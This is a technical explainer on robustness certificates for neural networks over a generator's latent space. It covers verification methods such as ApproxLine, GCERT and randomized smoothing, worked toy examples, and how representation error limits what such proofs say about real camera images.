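# What robustness certificates over a generative model's latent space say about real inputs

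## What does a certificate over a latent neighbourhood state?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays the same, or within stated bounds, for every input in some set. Engineers want this assurance for networks that recognise road signs or steer aircraft because it covers infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has tested. The network, written f, may be a classifier, which assigns an image to one of several categories, or a controller, which turns a camera image into an action such as a steering angle.

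Before anyone can prove anything, someone has to choose the set of inputs. Most work in the field takes a ball: all images whose pixel values lie within a small distance of one known image. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, write the resulting claim as

‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = ȳ

where x̄ is the known image, ȳ its correct label and ε the radius of the ball. A proof of this claim is a pixel certificate. A latent certificate replaces the ball with a set of images that a second neural network produces, so that the set can include changes of pose, age or lighting.

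### Changes that a pixel ball leaves out

A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but the distance between the two images is generally huge because dark pixels replace light ones along the outline of every object, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) rotated, shifted and rescaled every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. None of the altered images stayed inside the pixel balls in common use. They also searched a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels for combinations that would fool each model. A model trained to resist pixel noise classified 84.92% of the unaltered images correctly. Under the search, its accuracy fell to 18.51%, compared with 25.94% for a model without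 that training.

Enlarging the ball brings in images that people would label differently. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered handwritten digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, a usual limit for that dataset. In 21% of cases, people then read a different digit. On those images, models trained for pixel robustness agreed with the human reading less than 5% of the time, because they had been trained to ignore changes of that size.

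Some changes to an image can be described by a formula instead of a ball. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) points to methods that describe the rotation of a flat image by its parameters and bound those. A head turning in three dimensions is harder to describe, because the new image shows an ear that was hidden in the old one. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, list pose, viewpoint and occlusion among the changes that cannot be defined efficiently in mathematical terms but that a model can learn from data. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, remark that specifying the inputs of a network that taxis an aircraft down a runway would require defining all the images that look like a runway. Pixel noise around a few photographs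 does not cover skid marks or changes of light.

### Generators, codes and ranges

A generator G is a network that turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The latent space is the space of codes, usually with a standard Gaussian distribution over it. To produce a new image, we draw a random code and apply G. The range of G is the set of images it can produce from the allowed codes. Codes are usually much shorter than images. In the taxiing study, a code of two numbers, together with the aircraft's position and heading, determines an image of 128 pixels. An encoder assigns a code to a given image.

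A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The standard GAN has no encoder. A variational autoencoder trains an encoder together with a generator, called the decoder, so that decoding an image's code approximately restores the image and the codes stay close to a chosen distribution. An invertible flow generates images through a one-to-one map between codes and images of equal dimension, so every image has exactly one code.

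Generators are attractive for verification because a small step in the latent code often changes the image gradually. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then decoded the points on the straight segment between the two codes, which produced a face turning from one side to the other. Averaging the two photographs pixel by pixel would instead give a nonsensical double exposure, and any convex set of images that contains both photographs must also contain that average. They proved that 32 of the 40 facial attributes reported by a detector ("bald", "young" and so on) stayed the same along the latent segment. The published version, Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, adds age and hair colour to the changes that a generator can produce.

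### The formal statement

Choose a set Z of codes and a set Y of permitted outputs. A latent certificate is a proof that

for all z in Z, f(G(z)) is in Y.

For a classifier, Y usually contains only the correct label. Z may be a segment between two codes, a box in which selected coordinates vary, or a ball around one code. The composition of G and f is a neural network with z as its input, so existing verification programs can be applied to the statement. This construction has become a standard test for those programs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark that joins a generator of sheared digits to a digit classifier, and the task is to find a proof over a latent ball.

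Weaker certificates bound a probability. Mirman and colleagues moved a face's code along a path that added a moustache, and proved that the "no beard" attribute held on a fraction between 0.83522 and 0.83528 of the path. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) proposes a statement about the whole latent space: for a random code, with probability at least 1 − δ, every code within ε of it yields a correctly classified image.

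Each of these statements is about all codes in Z, so the proof applies only to images that G outputs. This is true even when Z is chosen using a real photograph. In the head-turning example, the endpoints of the segment are the codes of two photographs, but the images at those endpoints are the decoder's reconstructions, and the photographs themselves may lie outside the certified set.

Fijalkow and Gupta state their goal "for every real-life image", ask how anyone could quantify over such images, and openly substitute the generator's output. This requires the generator to produce a wide variety of images, almost all of them realistic, and to turn nearby codes into slightly changed versions of the same image. They checked realism by showing 100 generated digits to five people. Four of the digits were "rubbish" or misidentified, so a classifier could match human perception and still be correct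 on only 96% of that generator's output.

Wu and colleagues state that the guarantee is only as good as the generator in the specification. They add that a failed proof yields a counterexample, which an engineer can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. When verification succeeds, there is no counterexample to inspect, so a defect in the generator can go unnoticed.

### Four links from a generated image to a real one

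To conclude something about an image from a camera, one needs four further facts:

1. The real image lies in the generator's range, or near enough to it for the proof to carry over.
2. The range also contains the variations that the image will undergo in use.
3. The chosen set Z contains the codes of those variations, and no codes whose images ought to receive a different label.
4. The function in the proof is the function that runs in the deployed system.

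Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, put the two requirements on the range into one inequality. Let h(s, ω) be the image that the real camera records in state s (the vehicle's position and steering angle, say) under conditions ω such as the lighting. They assume that for every s and ω some code z gives

‖h(s, ω) − G(s, z)‖ ≤ ε,

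up to the usual technicality about limits. Their theorem then carries safety over to the real camera, provided that the proof covers every image within ε of a generated one. The added thickness matters, because a proof about the bare range would not be enough. The theorem does what a theorem should, but all the contact with reality is in the inequality, which Ma and colleagues assume. They say that in practice it comes down to enough training data and a rich enough generator.

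A certificate is easier to obtain when the generator lacks some variation. If a decoder renders every face without glasses, verification over Z never tests the classifier on glasses and may wrongly suggest that they do not affect its output. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn of this failure. In the extreme case, where the generator produces the same image for every code, any classifier that labels that image correctly is certified.

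Z can be badly chosen even when the generator is good. Hanspal and Lomuscio call an encoding loose if Z includes codes whose images fall outside the intended variation, and incomplete if some intended images have codes outside Z. With a GAN, it is hard to tell which of these problems an encoding has. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, observe that a GAN's noise inputs have no direct physical meaning, so a box of noise values doesn't correspond to a clear range of conditions. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) traces the problem to a mismatch of goals, because designers introduce latent variables to make the output diverse, while verification needs a tight set with a physical interpretation.

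Verification programs read a network in an exchange format, so the proof is about a translation of the original network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) also cites reported discrepancies between networks in real-number arithmetic and their floating-point counterparts. Preprocessing can fall outside the proof too. In the taxiing study, the camera delivers colour images of 200 × 360 pixels, but the controller receives greyscale images of 8 × 16. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists that reduction among the simplifications that made verification tractable. Another was replacing the original GAN with a smaller network that imitates it, so the certificate concerns the smaller network's range.

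### A generator whose range is a circle

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, illustrate their definitions with a generator simple enough to work through by hand:

G(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz).

An "image" here has two pixels, so it is a point in the plane, and the range is the circle of radius 1. Let the true label of a point be "east" if its first coordinate x₁ is positive and "west" otherwise. Suppose that the classifier computes the score

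x₁ − 30(r − 1),

where r is the point's distance from the origin, and outputs "east" when the score is positive. On the circle r equals 1, the second term vanishes, and the classifier is right for every code there is.

If Z is the set of codes from −1/12 to 1/12, it gives the arc within 30 degrees of due east. Every point on that arc has x₁ of at least 0.866, so every score is at least 0.866 and the certificate "for all z in Z, f(G(z)) = east" is valid with a comfortable margin.

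A real point at (1.05, 0) lies due east, and the nearest generated point is (1, 0), whose code is in the middle of Z. The real point's score is 1.05 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.45, so the classifier outputs "west". The proof is still correct because no code produces this point. If all the real data lay at radius 1.05, the classifier would mislabel every eastern point while labelling every generated point correctly.

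If the real points lay at radius 1.02, all those within 30 degrees of due east would be classified correctly, but the certificate would be exactly the same. The thickened proof that Ma and colleagues require does distinguish the two cases. The score never falls below about 0.28 at points within 0.02 of the arc, so the proof succeeds for that distance. For a distance of 0.05 it fails, as it should.

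Fawzi and colleagues distinguish in-distribution robustness from unconstrained robustness. At (1, 0), the in-distribution robustness is about 1.41, the shortest distance to the boundary of the "west" region when the endpoint must lie on the circle. The unconstrained robustness, which allows any endpoint in the plane, is about 0.034. It can never exceed the in-distribution robustness, and here it is about forty times smaller. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) reports that conventional adversarial robustness had no strong effect on robustness measured in latent space.

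The other links can also fail in this example. If real points move towards or away from the centre over time, widening Z does not help, because the code controls only the angle. If Z runs from −0.3 to 0.3, it reaches 108 degrees either side of due east, past the true boundary at 90. A proof that the classifier outputs "east" throughout Z would then show that the classifier is wrong between 90 and 108 degrees.

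Finally, suppose the deployed system rounds each coordinate to one decimal place before classifying. The code 1/24 lies in Z and produces the point (0.966, 0.259), which is on the circle and scores 0.966. After rounding, the classifier receives (1.0, 0.3), which scores about −0.32, so the system outputs "west" for a point that the certificate covers.

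## How are latent certificates computed?

A verification program receives G and f joined into a single network, along with the set Z of codes and a condition on the output.

Analysing the generator and classifier separately usually fails. Suppose a toy generator copies one number z between 0 and 1 into both pixels of a two-pixel image, and the classifier's score is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. Every generated image scores exactly 0.1. But if the program bounds the generator first and records only that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, the score could be anywhere from −0.9 to 1.1, so the program can't prove that it is positive. The pixels of a generated image vary together, and verification methods differ mainly in how much of that joint variation they keep and how much computation they need to do so.

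### Following a segment through the layers

Mirman and colleagues called their method ApproxLine in 2020 and GenProve in the 2021 publication. It takes Z to be the segment between two codes e₁ and e₂, that is, all codes

e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

A linear layer turns a segment into another segment, so the program only needs to compute the two new endpoints. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, bends the segment wherever one of its coordinates changes sign. The program cuts the segment at those points. The layer is linear on each piece, so the result is a chain of straight segments. Repeating this through every layer gives the exact set of outputs. This procedure comes from ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019.

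The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. This growth is often manageable in classifiers, but a good decoder bends the segment many times because it has to turn a straight path between codes into a curved path between images. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of very short neighbouring pieces with boxes and keeps the long pieces exact. A box records only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, so it contains the pieces it replaces and also points that no code produces. Boxing short pieces adds little extra space. ApproxLine then uses interval arithmetic to compute each box's new limits from its old ones at every layer.

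Mirman and colleagues work through an example with two neurons where the decoder meets the classifier. There, the latent segment has become a chain through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the shares of the original segment that map to them.

The next layer is a ReLU. The first and third pieces cross zero halfway along, so the program splits each into two pieces of weight 0.1, making six pieces. It then encloses the first five in a box with corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5) and gives the box their combined weight, 0.6. The last piece, from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), remains a segment with weight 0.4.

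After the final linear layer, the desired class has the higher score everywhere in the box. On the remaining segment, there is a point where the desired class scores 2.75 and the other class scores 3. The program tracked that segment exactly, so some code in Z produces these scores, and no certificate for all of Z is possible. We can still say that if we pick a point of Z uniformly at random, the classifier chooses the desired class with probability at least 0.6, the weight of the box. To sharpen this bound, the program can split the remaining segment at the point where the two scores are equal and add the weight of the part where the desired class scores higher.

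Here that gives the exact probability, because the box lies entirely on one side of the boundary. When a box straddles the boundary, the program has no record of where in the box the outputs lie, so it counts the box's weight towards the upper bound but not the lower one. In the deterministic version, a straddling box makes the proof fail, even if all the actual outputs inside it are correct.

### Results on faces

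The networks in the face experiments were large for their time. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and produced 64 × 64 pixel images, and the attribute detector had another 24,676 neurons. In the head-turning test, Mirman and colleagues compared four autoencoders with 32 or 64 latent dimensions. None of the 40 attributes describes pose, so ideally all should stay fixed while the head turns.

The figure of 32 attributes proved constant is a worst-case result. The upper and lower bounds on the average share of the path where an attribute stays correct differed by less than 0.000003, and each computation took under 50 seconds. In the moustache test, the program proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", did not change anywhere on the path.

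When an attribute does change, it isn't obvious which network caused it. The detector may be sensitive to pose, or the decoder may have altered the face while turning it. According to Mirman and colleagues, one can test a detector with a trusted generator, test a generator with a trusted detector, or trust neither and measure how consistent they are with each other. A claim about the detector alone therefore depends on assuming that the generator can be trusted.

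A larger comparison used 100 pairs of celebrity photographs with matching attributes. Each method had 60 seconds per pair to bound the share of the segment on which the attributes stayed the same. ApproxLine's bounds were on average less than 0.002 apart, and it needed less than 30 seconds. Its exact mode, which doesn't use boxes, often ran out of memory. A method based on a convex relaxation was the fastest but could not prove anything. On smaller networks for handwritten digits, the exact mode always finished but took more than twice as long as the relaxed mode. Two convex methods with greater precision still proved nothing on these networks.

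Random sampling also performed poorly in this comparison. Mirman and colleagues drew codes from the segment until a 99.99% confidence interval was narrower than 0.002, and the sampler frequently hit the time limit because an interval that narrow takes so many samples, roughly 3.8 million if an attribute holds on half of the segment.

### Choosing a direction that means something

Moving along a segment between two arbitrary codes may change several things in the image at once. The head-turning path is easy to interpret because its ends are mirror images, but most pairs of photographs aren't related so simply. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this problem with a framework called GCERT, which represents each kind of change as a direction v in latent space. Adding a multiple of v to an image's code z should, for example, make the image foggier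 or close a person's eyes. GCERT then verifies the segment from z to z + av, where a is the largest amount of change to consider.

GCERT relies on two properties of the latent space, independence and continuity. Independence means that moving along v changes only the intended feature. Continuity means that the image changes gradually with the code, so the segment passes through the intermediate degrees of the change. With both properties, the images along the segment show the chosen change in every degree up to the limit, and no other change. A verifier that analyzes the segment exactly therefore gives an exact answer for that change, as the generator renders it.

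ApproxLine could already verify a latent segment exactly. GCERT adds an argument for treating the segment as a faithful description of fog or closed eyes. This allows complete certification, in which the verifier reaches a definite yes or no, with a moderate amount of computation for weather filters, artistic style and changes of facial expression. Its applications include autonomous driving, and it also works with relaxed and probabilistic verifiers.

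The two properties bear on the meaning of the certificate and not on its validity. If v also darkens the background, the proof over the segment remains correct, but it is a proof about foggy images with dark backgrounds. Continuity is partly automatic, because every ReLU generator satisfies

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ C‖z − z′‖

for some constant C. The condition is only informative if C is reasonably small, and the study measures this constant without proving a bound on it. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* also places changes that the generator has not seen outside the guarantee. If the training images contain fog but no snow, the certificate for fog gives no information about snow.

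### Sets with more than one dimension

In a 64-dimensional latent space, a random code has zero probability of falling on a given segment, and a certificate for the segment does not cover codes just beside it. Several methods therefore verify boxes or other solid regions, although this requires harder computations.

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, wanted to cover nearly the whole latent space at once. Their method, DFV, puts the decoder of a variational autoencoder in front of the network and lets every latent coordinate range from −c to c. They tested it on small pictures of clothing with properties such as "whenever the network's top choice is a sneaker, it ranks sandal above shirt". Nnenum, one of the three verifiers they tried, proved 25 problems for the decoder's images that the verifiers could not prove for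 arbitrary pixel values. The 25 must include repeats, because the benchmark has 20 properties and each was run five times.

To get these proofs, they had to shrink the decoder to two latent coordinates and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons. They also replaced its smooth output function with a piecewise-linear approximation, because most of the verifiers accepted only piecewise-linear functions. For larger decoders, and for a drone controller with over 475,000 neurons, they did not use the verifiers and only searched for counterexamples. The decoder improved this search, since many of the counterexamples found with one were recognisable as boots or trousers, while those found without one looked like random noise.

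For a fixed c, the cube also contains a smaller share of codes as the latent space gains dimensions. Toledo and colleagues used c = 3 for the clothing proofs. A standard Gaussian coordinate lies between −3 and 3 with probability 0.9973, so with two coordinates the cube contains 99.5% of codes. With 512 coordinates, the number they used for the drone, a cube with the same c would contain 0.9973^512, or about 25%. A larger c increases the share but also enlarges the set to verify.

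In *Generate and Verify* (2020), Serrano, Sylla and Warren gave the generator's inputs a physical meaning from the start. Their decoder takes a car's distance d from a lane marking and its angle θ to the marking, and draws the view from the car as a 16 × 16 image. The network under test estimates the distance from the image. The correct output now depends on the code, and the statement to prove is

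|f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

for all d and θ in a cell. They divided the range of positions into 400 cells, as the aircraft taxiing study also divides its states, and ran a solver on each. It proved 218 cells correct, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no conclusion on 126.

The run took 208 hours of wall-clock time even for images this small, with up to five cells in progress at once. Each failure is reported as a position on the road, which is more useful to an engineer than an arbitrary latent code. A second experiment added a learned latent coordinate for gaps in the painted line and relaxed the tolerance to half a metre, and the solver then proved 89 of 242 cells. All the training images came from a driving simulator, so these proofs are two steps removed from a real road. The decoder only approximates the simulator's images, and those only approximate what a camera would record.

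By 2025 the computations had become much faster. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, verified steering networks on simulated 80 × 64-pixel camera images, using a decoder with eight latent dimensions. One of the networks was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image architecture. They grouped the codes of training images by steering action, drew a convex region around each group, and checked whether the steering output stayed within the expected range throughout the region. On clean images, all ten checks succeeded, each in under a second. With decoders trained on images of varying brightness or motion blur, 45 of 50 checks succeeded.

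Verifying the same networks over ranges of pixel values took roughly seven to eleven times as long. Parameshwaran and Wang attribute the difference to the size of the latent input, which has eight numbers instead of 5,120. However, the faster proof does not replace the slower one, because the two cover different sets of images.

Parameshwaran and Wang state a theorem that the controller's minimum over the decoded images of a region equals the joined network's minimum over the region's codes, which is true by the definition of a decoded image. In the proof, they then conclude that the same holds for the set of camera images, which does not follow. To connect decoded images to camera images, they assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the controller's output by at most a small ε, and they aim for an ε of about 1% of the output. One can measure this change on the images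 at hand, but the verifier does not check it for new ones.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a method for verifying generators with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid. The method encloses the function between simpler bounds and tightens them where they are too loose. The paper describes earlier work with generators as restricted to piecewise-linear networks, but the solver that Serrano and colleagues used could already handle smooth functions, although slowly. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid the decoder altogether by attaching an invertible encoding head to the network under test.

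Results still depend heavily on which verification program is used. On the generated-digit benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), successful programs took about 6 to 61 seconds per proof, while others recorded no result on many of the same problems. These images are small, and large modern image generators are far bigger than the networks in any of these experiments.

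### Certifying a vote under latent noise

Randomized smoothing only requires running the network many times, not analyzing its layers, so the computation it needs grows slowly with network size. However, it certifies a smoothed classifier rather than the original one. The original classifier f assigns the class h(z) = f(G(z)) to the image with code z. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of z, applies h, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class.

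Suppose that class A comes up with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB. We want to know how far the code can move, by a vector δ, before A could lose the vote. The noisy codes that h assigns to A form a region of unknown shape, with probability at least pA. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, the shape whose probability falls most under the shift is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. Even in that worst case, A keeps a probability of at least

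Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. By the same reasoning, the probability of any other class rises to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

A is certain to win as long as the first expression exceeds the second. Since Φ is increasing, we can compare what stands inside it, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For example, suppose there is a single latent coordinate, σ = 0.5, and h returns "cat" for every code except those between 0.15 and 0.25, where it returns "dog". At z = 0, the noisy code lands in the dog interval with probability Φ(0.5) − Φ(0.3), or about 0.074, so pB is 0.074 and pA is 0.926. Then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.45 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.45, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.9, or about 0.72.

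The whole dog interval lies inside that radius. At the code 0.2, f outputs "dog", but the certificate for "cat" is still correct because "cat" wins the vote around 0.2. The certificate therefore applies only to a system that classifies by this vote. Such a system has to start from a code, add noise to it, decode each noisy version and classify the results. A camera supplies an image rather than a code, so the system also needs a way to obtain a code.

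In practice, one estimates pA from a finite number of runs and uses a lower confidence limit, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The number of runs also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 runs return "cat", the 99.9% lower limit for pA is 0.9931, and with σ = 0.5 and pB set to 1 − pA, the radius is about 1.23. With 10,000 such runs, the radius is still only about 1.60.

The radius is the same in every latent direction, whether that direction changes the lighting or the person's identity. In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Perez (2023) seeks a more interpretable, formal description of how far a face's attributes can vary without changing the recognition model's output.

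### What each kind of answer promises

| Guarantee | What a positive answer means | What it means if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every code in Z gives a permitted output. | There is a code that fails, or the program ran out of time or memory. |
| Relaxed | Every code in Z gives a permitted output. | Nothing follows. The apparent failure may come from points that the relaxation added. |
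| Proven bounds on a probability | The share of Z with permitted outputs lies between two limits. | The limits are too far apart to be useful. |
| Sampled estimate | That share lies in an interval, with a stated confidence. | More samples are needed. |
| Smoothing | The vote stays the same within a radius, with a stated confidence. | The vote was too close, or there were too few runs. |

A successful relaxed proof is as strong as an exact one, because the relaxation only adds points to the set being checked. Sampling cannot prove that a property holds for every code in Z, however many samples are drawn, because they can all miss a failure confined to a tiny part of Z. This limitation matters most when someone may be deliberately searching for the failure.

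The probabilities also depend on a distribution the analyst chose. In the moustache test, it was uniform along one path from one face, so the proven 83.5% is a share of that path. It does not estimate how often the detector would be right about people with moustaches.

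## What follows for a real image that the generator cannot produce?

The representation error of a real image x is its distance from the nearest image in the generator's range:

E(x) = min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖.

*Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (Smedemark-Margulies, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines it this way, using Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixel values). Distances in this section are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

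The representation error is positive for nearly every photograph. A generator with 100 latent coordinates has a range of at most 100 dimensions, while a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (Gunn, Cocola and Hand, 2022) points out that most images do not lie exactly in such a range. Sensor noise alone is enough to move an image off it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves a 64 × 64 colour image by about 1.1, and 100 latent coordinates can reproduce almost none of that movement. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (Asim, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) also cites sensor noise as a reason why real images fill all the available dimensions, and it uses invertible flows, whose representation error is zero by design.

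A certificate covers only the codes in Z, so the relevant distance is from x to the nearest image generated from those codes. That distance is at least E(x) and may be much larger.

### Why the certificate alone settles nothing about x

Suppose a verifier has proved that f(G(z)) is "cat" for every z in Z, and x is a real image that G cannot produce. Let f′ be a classifier that agrees with f everywhere except at x, where it outputs "dog". The two classifiers give the same output on every generated image, so every latent certificate for f also holds for f′. If x shows a cat and f labels it correctly, f′ mislabels x despite having the same certificate, so the certificate alone cannot establish that a classifier labels x correctly.

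Real networks are continuous, so they cannot change their output at a single isolated point. This does not help much. If Z is closed and bounded, x lies at some distance d > 0 from the certified images, and we can add to the "dog" score the function

M · max(0, 1 − ‖x′ − x‖/d),

where x′ is the input. This function is zero on every certified image and equals M at x, so a large enough M makes the classifier output "dog" there. But it has a slope of M/d, which is steep when x is close to the certified images. A limit on how fast the scores can change would therefore exclude this construction for small d.

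In the face experiments of Mirman and colleagues, even the reference answer came from a generated image. Each attribute had to keep the value the detector assigned to the first photograph's reconstruction, not to the photograph itself.

### Carrying the guarantee across the gap

Let S contain a real image and all the real variations of it that matter, and suppose that three conditions hold:

1. Every image in S lies within δ of G(z) for some z in Z.
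2. f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z.
3. For every z in Z, f has a pixel certificate of radius greater than δ at G(z).

Then f outputs y on every image in S. To prove this, take any x′ in S and choose a z in Z with ‖x′ − G(z)‖ ≤ δ. The pixel certificate at G(z) covers x′, so f(x′) = f(G(z)) = y.

The second condition is the latent certificate. The first corresponds to the inequality that Ma and colleagues assume, and a verification program cannot prove it because it concerns photographs that mostly do not exist yet. We could check the condition for a photograph we already have, but we could also just run f on that photograph. The guarantee is useful for variations nobody has recorded. An engineer can measure δ on a sample of these variations, and the conclusion then depends on how well the sample represents the rest.

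The third condition asks for pixel certificates at infinitely many images. Networks with a known limit on their steepness make this practical. Take a two-class network that computes a score s and chooses the class by its sign, and suppose

|s(a) − s(b)| ≤ K‖a − b‖

for all images a and b. The pixel radius at a is then at least |s(a)|/K, a standard fact on which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, base their certificates. So instead of proving s(G(z)) > 0 for all z in Z, the verifier proves s(G(z)) > Kδ. This is still a statement about codes, only with a stricter threshold, and it delivers the second and third conditions together. LipNeXt networks have K = 1 by construction.

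Randomized smoothing certifies a radius around one image at a time. If the generated image moves by at most L per unit of latent distance, a certified radius R at G(z₀) guarantees a radius of at least R − Lρ at the image generated from any code within ρ of z₀. The certificate therefore meets the third condition on that latent ball if R > δ + Lρ. But then every image in S is within R of G(z₀), so the pixel certificate at G(z₀) is sufficient by itself. The generator helps only when the images generated from Z extend beyond one pixel ball, and smoothing then requires many certificates, one for each ball.

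### Comparing δ with certified radii

Suppose a generator reconstructs 64 × 64 colour images, with values from −1 to 1, with a root-mean-square error of 0.053. If the mean runs over all 12,288 values, the distance is

0.053 × √12,288 ≈ 5.9.

Pixel certificates usually use values from 0 to 1, and on that scale the distance is half as large, about 2.9. If the mean were instead taken over the 4,096 pixels, after adding each pixel's three squared colour differences, the distance would be 1.7. The figure of 2.9 is also based on an average over many images, so a δ of 2.9 would exclude every image with an above-average error.

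Some of the largest certified radii come from smoothing. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) add noise to copies of the input and remove it in one step with a diffusion model (a generative model trained to remove noise). They then classify the results and take the majority vote. The denoiser's mistakes make the images unlike the classifier's training data, and they found that this distortion grows with the noise. They therefore trained the classifier on the noise that did the most damage. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this certified 64% of images at radius 1, compared with 59% for training on randomly chosen noise.

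The last column of this table converts the same root-mean-square error to each image size, taking 224 × 224 as the usual size for ImageNet.

| Test images | Share classified correctly and certified | Distance to cover |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Hedayatnia and colleagues: 46.6% at radius 1 | 1.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 64 × 64 | Hu and colleagues: 35.0% at radius 0.14, 18.0% at 0.42 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Hu and colleagues: 22.4% at radius 1 | 10.3 |
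| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Hedayatnia and colleagues: 64% at radius 1, 29% at radius 3 | 10.3 |

For 64 × 64 images, the required radius is about seven times the largest one in the table. The smoothing result at radius 3 can't be compared directly with a δ of 2.9, because it is for larger images, where the same error per value adds up to a longer distance. It also rests on only 100 test images. All these shares describe real test photographs, whereas the transfer argument requires certificates at generated images.

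The number of votes also caps the radius, at about 3.2 for 10,000 votes and noise of standard deviation 1. A radius of 2.9 requires the lower confidence limit on the winning share to reach about 99.8%.

### Representation errors that researchers have measured

Most measurements come from research on inverse problems, where the task is to recover an image from incomplete or noisy data. One approach is to search a generator's latent space for the code whose image best fits the data. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2017) proves that, given enough random measurements, the distance between the recovered image and the true one is very likely to be at most six times the representation error, plus terms for noise and imperfect search. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents representation error as a basic limit, since no method confined to the generator's range can exactly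 recover an image far from that range.

Giving the search the complete image isolates the representation error. For handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and a variational autoencoder with 20 latent coordinates, *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* reports a mean squared error of 0.005 per pixel, or a distance of 2.0. For 64 × 64 faces and a GAN with 100 latent coordinates, it reports an error of 0.020 per pixel, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a distance of 7.8 if "per pixel" means per colour value, and 4.5 if it means per pixel position. Both distances for faces are well above the 2.9 of the worked example.

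Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues report error as peak signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 20 decibels means a root-mean-square error of one tenth of the full pixel range, and each further 20 decibels divides the error by ten. Their GAN, which produces 128 × 128 faces, reached only 20.5 decibels even on images from its own training set, a distance of about 21. On images the GAN had generated, the search reached 55.7 decibels, a distance of about 0.4. Using six times as many restarts and four times as many steps did not improve recovery of real images.

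These checks suggest that the generator's range, not the search, is the limiting factor. They are not conclusive, because a search that works on generated images may still get stuck on real ones. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* explicitly assumes that the search does not get stuck. Because that assumption may fail, the measured distances are only upper bounds on E(x). Upper bounds are enough for the transfer argument, which works with any code in Z whose image lies within δ of x, even if another code's image is closer.

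More latent coordinates reduce the error. In *Out-of-Sample Testing for GANs* (2019), reconstructions were generally poor with 16 coordinates, while the best GAN exceeded 26 decibels with 256. At 64 × 64 pixels, 26 decibels would be a distance of 5.6. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues removed the first layers of a trained generator and searched over the inputs to the remaining ones. Their GAN then reconstructed its training images at 42.3 decibels, or a distance of about 1.7. However, the shortened network no longer produces natural images from random codes, so a latent certificate for it would have to cover many irrelevant images. When they tried to train GANs in the shortened form from the start, training collapsed within the first pass through the data. Gunn and colleagues prepared the intermediate layers for this kind of search during training. With one search method, this improved recovery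 from incomplete data by up to 1.9 decibels, which shortens the distance by about a fifth.

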